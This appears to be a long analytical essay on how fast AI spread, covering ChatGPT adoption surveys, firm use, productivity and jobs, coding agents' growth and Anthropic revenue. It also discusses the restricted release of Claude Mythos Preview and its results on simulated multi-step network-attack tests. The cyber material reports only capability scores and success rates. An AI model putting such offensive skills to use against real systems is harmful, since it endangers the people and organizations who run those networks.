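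Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's counts of weekly users, but the counts are at least roughly comparable with each other. By these counts, most of ChatGPT's growth came long after the launch. Three-quarters of the weekly users in September 2026 had arrived since December 2024, when ChatGPT was two years old. The number of users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024 but rose by only half in the ten months to September 2026. In absolute terms, the largest increase was the 500 million gained between December 2024 and November 2025. The people who joined then got a much better product than the one OpenAI had launched, so the launch alone can't explain why they came.

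### Comparison with the computer and the internet

New technologies have generally spread faster over time, so ChatGPT should have spread faster than older ones even if there was nothing special about it. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, tries to account for this by extending the historical trend to 2022. It finds that a typical technology launched that year would take about ten years to be adopted, give or take a few years depending on how widespread use must be to count as adoption. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans.

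Epoch AI adds that the share had reached 30% about six months later. Weekly use is unlikely to have tripled so quickly, because surveys found a much smaller rise in the use of any generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material) over roughly the same period. The 10% and 30% figures may come from different kinds of data. But ChatGPT would still be well ahead of the historical trend without the 30% figure.

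*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, offers the most careful comparison of how quickly workers adopted generative AI and computers. In 1984, the Census Bureau had asked American workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. The economists asked nearly the same question about generative AI, using a sample chosen to match the working-age population. They measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, the IBM PC in 1981 for computers and ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI.

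| Technology | Years since first mass-market product | Adults using it | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% | not measured separately |
| Generative AI, 2024, first published | 2 | 39% | 27% |
| Generative AI, 2024, revised | 2 | 45% | 31–33% |
| Generative AI, May 2026 | 3½ | 62% | 45% |

The figures for adult use of the computer and the internet come from Harvard Gazette (2024), which interviewed Deming about the survey.

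The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as computers had, but the version published in 2026 found that it had spread faster. Both versions found that it had spread faster than computers overall, mainly because far more people used it outside work than had used computers at home.

The comparison unduly favors generative AI, as Bick and his co-authors partly acknowledge. Home computers were expensive in 1984, and early internet users needed a modem and a contract with a service provider, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. When a worker in 1984 reported using a computer, an employer had usually paid for it, presumably expecting it to be worth the money. Someone who occasionally asks a free chatbot questions also counts as a user, even though nobody had to decide it was worth paying for.

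People could buy personal computers several years before the IBM PC, and developers could use GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT. Measuring from these earlier products would make adoption of both technologies look slower.

Measures of how much people use generative AI are less impressive than counts of users. In late 2024, among people who used it for work, 34% had used it every workday in the previous week and 14% had not used it at all that week. About a fifth spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers were using generative AI during 1 to 5% of all American working hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that in 2026 nearly 90% of users used it weekly but only about a quarter used it daily.

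### A jump, then a steady climb

The three economists have repeated their survey every quarter. Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts the share of working-age adults using generative AI at 44.6% in August 2024 and 61.8% in May 2026, an average rise of about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. If almost nobody used it before ChatGPT, the share must have risen by an average of more than six points a quarter between the launch and the first survey. Individual adoption therefore rose quickly in the first two years, then more slowly and fairly steadily.

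That climb is still quick. The ratio of users to non-users rose by about 50% a year between the first and the latest survey. The equivalent figure for smartphones was 58% a year from 2008 to 2013, although that was based on the phones people bought, not on how many people owned a smartphone.

Use at work is harder to interpret, because the choice of starting month can decide whether growth looks strong or weak. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using generative AI at work fell from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% that November, then rose every quarter to 45.2% in May 2026. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that daily use at work had barely risen, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, used the same survey but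 compared one November with the next, and found that daily use had grown by about a third, to 12%.

Other surveys also conflict. Mint cites one by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. A real fall of that size in three months would be surprising, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that use kept rising in both Gallup's polls and the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The slow climb is more believable, but the conflicting results are a reason not to read much into any single quarter.

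### Rivals and investors

Other companies changed their plans within weeks of the launch. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January Microsoft, which had already invested in OpenAI, announced a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion. In early February Google and Microsoft presented chatbots a day apart. An advertisement showed Google's chatbot making a factual mistake, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

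Google already had the technology, so ChatGPT's launch mainly changed its view of what the public wanted and what it might lose to a competitor. The iPhone had a similar effect on other phone makers, but Google responded much faster because it could put an existing model on a web page in a few months, while phone makers had to design and manufacture new devices.

Spending on hardware rose after the launch. In May 2023 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50% more than analysts had expected. Allen cites research by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas that found a distinct jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023.

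Investment was thus a wider effect that came quickly, before most firms were using the technology. Investors were paying for uptake they expected later. In late 2025 Mint reported that big technology companies would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. It cited an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify the spending. AI revenue at the time was about $50 billion.

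### Firms and the changed question

The best figures for American firms, which come from a Census Bureau survey, show no sign of a similar jump. Every two weeks the bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and accounting.

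| Period | In producing goods or services | In any business function |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 4.6% | |
| September 2025 | 10% | |
| November 2025 | | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | | 17–20% |

The first three figures come from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, and the last row comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

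AI use rises gradually within each column. Between the two columns it rises by nearly three-quarters in two months, but most of that rise came from the new wording. Allen found that the change added 47% to the measured rate in professional services, where AI often helps to produce what the firm sells, and 159% in manufacturing. A factory that used a chatbot to write its advertisements might well have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

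In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's launch, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services. Its data don't cover the first months after the launch, but reported use was low when the series began, which rules out a large jump before then.

It may seem odd that 45% of workers use generative AI for their jobs when fewer than 20% of firms use any AI at all. Much of the gap disappears once firms are weighted by size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of the workforce. Suppose 17% of these small firms use AI and 38% of larger ones do. Then the share of firms using AI is

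$$0.95 \times 17\% + 0.05 \times 38\% \approx 18\%$$

while the share of workers whose firm uses AI is

$$0.27 \times 17\% + 0.73 \times 38\% \approx 32\%$$

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports both figures for the winter of 2025–26. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from employees who use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. Owners and managers may also answer no if the use seems too minor to mention.

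Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. Allen cites one by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. He suggests that executives know more about what their firms are doing but may also feel pressure to report using AI.

Surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey do show something like a jump in AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of respondents whose organizations used AI in at least one business function rose from 50% in 2022 to 55% in 2023 and 78% in 2024. It then reached 88% in 2025 and 89% in 2026, when the question was about regular use. The sharpest rise came more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. McKinsey's respondents are far from typical, though. Among the 2026 respondents for whom the report gives organization size, more than a third worked for organizations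 with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The surveys also count an organization as using AI even if only one department uses it.

By 2026, growth among McKinsey's respondents came less from new users than from existing users doing more. Forty percent of respondents at the largest organizations reported scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. Some of this growth came from coding agents, whose sudden rise began in 2025.

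### Why wide use has had small effects

The increase in use has not yet produced a matching increase in profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had increased their organization's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

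The two findings are compatible if the personal gains are small. In 2024, Bick and colleagues asked users of generative AI how much longer their work would have taken without it. On average, users reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes. Bick and colleagues estimated that even if workers spent all the saved time working, productivity would rise by only 1.1%. Many firms would struggle to notice a change that small in their accounts. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, or spend it on something other than more work.

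Executives report equally small effects. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, summarizes a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that researchers published early in 2026. Although 69% of the firms used some form of AI, 89% reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

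One reason may be that workers still use AI for only part of their jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using it, and no task exceeded 70%. A Washington Center for Equitable Growth column (2026) by the same researchers reports some of the extremes, with 87% of computer research scientists using it but only 5% of animal caretakers.

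The type of work does not fully explain who uses generative AI. Standard predictions based on what the technology could do suggested that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17% did. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably hold them back. Use also varied widely among people doing nearly identical jobs. People who had used it for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks than newer users did, which suggests that people first learn to use it for one purpose and then find others. If so, workers will continue to find more uses for it, but gradually.

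McKinsey found that its most successful respondents redesigned their work around AI rather than just adding it to existing routines. Factories similarly took decades to rearrange around electric motors. McKinsey's evidence is weak, however, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work. Small businesses show a similar gap between using AI and building it into their operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, in which the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it.

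### Jobs, and the case of young workers

Total employment has changed even less than productivity. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of firms said AI had not affected how many people they employed over the previous three years. Among the Goldman Sachs businesses that used AI, 84% said it had not changed their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

Companies have so far overestimated workforce cuts from AI. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026, only about half as many reported a reduction, but the share expecting one in the following year had risen to 39%.

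The effects could be large for particular groups even if they are small on average. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Beginners could plausibly suffer first, because a firm can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone, and because they often do the routine writing, research and coding that a chatbot can help with.

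Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and firms may be less willing to hire beginners whom they cannot easily train in person. Comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily they can be done remotely would help separate the two causes. AI is the likelier cause if young people have lost ground equally in both kinds of job, but remote work probably explains much of the gap if the losses are mainly in jobs that people can do from home.

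## Coding agents, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent is a program that carries out a programming task described in ordinary words. It reads the code, edits files, runs the result and tries again if a test fails. It uses the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, but a developer who asked ChatGPT for code in 2023 had to paste the answer into the right file and report any errors back. In 2025 and 2026 developers adopted agents so quickly that Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, ran short of computing power. Researchers were regularly testing new models by then, so capability is better measured here than in most of the earlier cases.

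### Autocomplete, then agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. The first was autocomplete. GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Copilot suggested the next few lines as a developer typed.

In February 2025, GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot and Anthropic released Claude Code. These agents worked while the developer watched. Agents that worked unattended followed in May, when OpenAI released Codex and GitHub let developers assign tasks to Copilot. Developers could soon use Claude Code and Codex either way.

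No single launch stands out as ChatGPT's did. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of new Claude Code users rose sharply around late May 2025, when Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4. The number of new Codex users jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave Codex access to the internet.

### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. The best score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the starting month. The pace of progress increased in the spring of 2024, almost a year before the first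 coding agents, and then stayed steady while their use surged.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

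Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

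The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to only about a month of progress at this pace.

A twelvefold rise in a year means the time horizon doubled about every 100 days. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months over the whole record since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. Progress was gradual only in the sense that its rate was fairly steady. Because agents were improving so fast, unlike the dictation software in the opening example, a rapid rise in their use needs less explanation.

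### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how many people use coding agents, because Anthropic also sells its models for other purposes, such as customer service, and because revenue rises when existing users do more. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports that much of the growth in early 2026 came from corporate customers, who were increasingly using Claude Code.

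Anthropic has usually published its run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026) explains that companies typically multiply the latest month by 12. If the run rate goes from $R_1$ to $R_2$ in $t$ years, the annualized growth is

$$G = \left(\frac{R_2}{R_1}\right)^{1/t}$$

| Period | Run rate at start | Run rate at end | Actual growth | Annualized growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
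| 2025 | about $1 billion | about $9 billion | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| January to 6 April 2026 | about $9 billion | over $30 billion | 3.3-fold | about 100-fold |
| January to mid-May 2026 | about $9 billion | over $47 billion | 5.2-fold | about 90-fold |

The last figure is rough because Anthropic (2026) said only that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month". The annualized rate would be about 150-fold if that happened on 1 May and about 60-fold if near the end of the month.

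Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year. "And yet we saw 80x," he said, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*. The 80x was first-quarter growth expressed as an annual rate, so revenue had roughly tripled in those three months. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article mistakenly reports 80-fold growth for the quarter.

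### Was growth already that fast?

A sceptic could say that nothing much happened in 2026. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and growth at that rate always looks recent, as it did with the early web. The filings for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, from October and November 2026, make it possible to check. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue for the first half of 2026 and for its second quarter, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) gives the second quarter's growth, and Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's figures for the third. The other quarters follow by subtraction and division:

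| Quarter | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $0.38 billion | $4.7 billion | 13-fold |
| April–June | $0.79 billion | $11.6 billion | 15-fold |
| July–September | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 12-fold |

These figures agree well with the run rates. A run rate of $47 billion is $3.9 billion a month, almost exactly what Anthropic took in per month in the second quarter.

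Year over year, revenue grew 12 to 15 times in every quarter, not far above the old rate. But quarter-over-quarter growth surged and then slowed. Revenue grew 2.4 times between the first and second quarters of 2026 (36-fold annualized) and 1.5 times between the second and third (less than fivefold annualized, and below the company's plan).

AI Impacts measures a jump by how much time it gains on the earlier trend. If Anthropic's revenue run rate had kept growing tenfold a year after the end of 2025, it would have reached $47 billion in about mid-September 2026. It reached that level in May, four months early. By the third quarter the lead had shrunk to about three months. A jump of this size is small by historical standards and smaller than most estimates of Mosaic's effect on the web.

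With growth this fast, however, a few months makes a large difference to revenue. On the tenfold trend, the run rate in mid-May would have been about $21 billion, less than half the actual figure. A company that has to order computing power in advance can end up badly short even if its long-run forecast was nearly right.

### What changed

More computing power probably didn't cause the surge. Anthropic was short of it at the time, which probably held growth back. Claude Code users complained in the spring about tighter usage limits, and in May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's xAI had built. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs rose only 300%.

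A reliability threshold is a better explanation. A model with a one-hour time horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks. With $\beta = 1$ in METR's formula, a round number chosen for illustration, a model with Opus 4.5's horizon would fail about one in six of those tasks, and a model with Opus 4.6's horizon about one in thirteen. A developer who must check every result and redo the failures may find the first model a waste of time and the last one worth paying for.

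Programmers' reactions to Opus 4.5 point the same way. Many regarded it as a leap in agentic coding, but its time horizon was only about 50% longer than that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, which was no faster than the trend. If they were right about how much more useful it was, the usefulness jumped without a matching jump in measured capability. (Opus 4.6 was somewhat ahead of the trend.)

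Demirer and colleagues have more direct evidence. They followed only developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that newcomers could not affect the result. The tool's effect on how much code these developers produced levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November. A similar group who adopted Copilot in 2022, when its model did not change, showed no such rise. Developers normally learn to use a tool gradually, so the better model is the more natural explanation for the sharp rise. But the Claude Code data end in December, so they cover only a few weeks after the release of Opus 4.5.

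Habit seems to have mattered too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI coding tools without limits on spending. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers could not separate the effect of greater use from that of new models. When they added a fake model release, dated August 2025, to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

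Between July 2025 and April 2026 the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 for each developer submitting code, while the number of submissions per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the increase came from a switch from Cursor, an AI code editor that the company dropped in February. Even so, it helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could grow so fast without similar growth in the number of customers. Kahawatungu reports that by September 2026 existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If that figure covers all existing customers, they account for roughly three-quarters of revenue. Much of the surge therefore came from heavier use, and the number of users may have risen more smoothly.

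The most likely explanation is that models became reliable enough around the end of 2025 to do longer tasks, and developers who already had the tools then delegated much more of their work. That would explain both the timing and the spending, though there is little evidence about the timing.

### Twice the code at one company

The company that He and colleagues studied is also the best-documented case of how agents affected output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it adds them to the program. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

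Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI did not change at the same time. They estimated that AI increased output by 46%. Two other standard methods gave an average gain of 14 to 18%, and one of those results was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

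Engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why an earlier trial, in which experienced open-source programmers worked on mature code, found that AI made them 19% slower.

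Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

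*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by coding agents in popular public projects, although someone may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

Less human review did not obviously lower quality at the company, and its developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. The study had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, so problems may still appear.

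### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the gain in the software that developers release. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

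| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The first two columns show effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Some of the increase may reflect developers adopting tools when they were about to be busy. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. AI's effect on commits is much too large for timing alone to explain. The effect on releases is less certain. It was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of Codex and of Copilot's agent mode.

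The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people must do some work at every stage, such as deciding what to build or checking that the parts fit together. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and people do no more work at the next, output there is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which makes $\rho = -3$. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. After five stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

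Agents did better than this because they also help with the later stages. Codex, for example, can write the code and open the pull request itself. As agents take over more of the process, more of the gain should reach the finished product. These values come from a very simplified model, though, and the researchers consider them only suggestive.

### More apps, but no more use

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Google Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play stopped.

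Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps was flat or falling in all three stores. They measured use by counting downloads, or ratings in Apple's case, over the apps' first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the extra apps did not give people products better suited to their tastes either, which goes a little too far. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. The flat totals are better evidence that consumers gained little. They may have stayed flat because the new apps were poor or because people had no more time to find and try them. App store data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is probably much of what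 Anthropic's corporate customers are paying for.

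## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a model first released to a few

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to about fifty organizations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Nine weeks later the company released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Until then, outsiders could read about what Mythos Preview had done, but very few could use it. The case helps show whether a technology needs many users before it has wider effects.

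### From a leak to a general release

The public first heard of the model in March, when Fortune reported on a data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use in total.

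Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other AI models to have it soon. The company wanted to give defenders a head start and develop safeguards before offering such a model to everyone.

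On 9 June Anthropic decided the safeguards were good enough. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two new models are the same underlying system with different restrictions. Mythos 5 went to the existing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though Anthropic admitted it would affect some harmless requests. Both models cost 40% as much as Mythos Preview.

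The first general release lasted three days. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models for all customers after the American government ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July (*Fable's return and fallout*). In October Anthropic opened a larger programme for security professionals to apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

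### How governments, banks and security firms reacted

Early comments were mostly favourable. On the day of the announcement, Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me". A day later, Carvão wrote in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) that the restriction departed from how companies had previously released their leading models.

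Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, got early access and published its results in April. It advised organizations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Anthropic had been talking to American officials before the announcement, but the American government took its most drastic step only in June, after the public release.

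The partners named in April included one bank, JPMorganChase, and the security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Other security firms were less enthusiastic. On 18 May, Jowers (2026) warned in *Mythos or mirage*, published by Airbus's security business, that the headlines hid "significant operational liabilities" for the teams that would have to run such a system.

Some people suspected that the restriction was partly marketing. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat announcements of new models, including Mythos, as advertising for customers and investors. Anthropic had a motive, since it filed confidentially to go public about a week before it released Fable 5. In April, outsiders could not check most of the thousands of flaws, because Anthropic described only some that developers had already fixed. For many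 of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that could later show it had not changed the details. But the developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched the flaws in their software, and the British tests found a real advance, though a narrower one than the publicity suggested.

### Near trend on one measure, ahead on another

In May the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm about METR's latest chart of time horizons, which put Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objected that the chart covers only software tasks and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he added that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

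By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In May the institute tested a newer version, which also finished a second exercise called Cooling Tower (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

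| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | |
| The Last Ones, attempts finished | none | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, attempts finished | none | none | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview stood out much less on short, separate tasks. It completed more than 85% of the institute's "apprentice" challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models did about as well. A jump in one skill may barely move a broad index if the new model is only slightly better on most of the other tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing of scores on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so equal gains in points need not be equally important in practice.

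AI models' cyber skills seem to have improved faster than before. The institute estimated in November 2025 that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a new trend. But two companies had built such models within a few months, so Anthropic could not have kept the capability scarce for long by restricting its own.

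### Thirty-two steps in a row

Some of the contrast comes from what each measure counts. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and each step is independent of the others, its chance of completing all $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If a task takes 32 steps, a model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step finishes about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes about 19% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. The 98% model would score only eight percentage points higher than the 90% model on a test of single steps, but it would finish the task about fifteen times as often.

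The institute's results allow a rough check. If the first failure ended every attempt, the average number of steps completed would be

$$E = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

An average of 16 steps then implies that Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 95.3% of steps, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6% for Mythos Preview. On this reading, the newer model roughly halved the failure rate per step, a large improvement but less startling than going from no finished attempts to three.

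At those success rates, however, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, and both did worse. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but a likely reason is that a few steps are much harder than the rest, so a model can do well on average and still keep stopping at the same place. Something like this happened in Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part.

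Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification. How well a model understands the network early on probably affects its success at many later steps. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps in half its attempts and at 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it finishes about 39% of the time instead of 19%. A model can also recover from a failed step by trying again or taking another route. The AI Security Institute found that models got further when they could use more computation, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest limit the institute tried.

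The simulated company was an easier target than many real ones because it had no staff fighting back, it lacked common defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How withholding changes the public step

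A company that keeps improving its models while the public waits will eventually release a larger improvement all at once. If capability grows by $g$ a year, the company normally releases a model every $\tau$ years, and it holds one release back by a further $L$ years while its research continues, the public sees a step of

$$\Delta = g\,(\tau + L)$$

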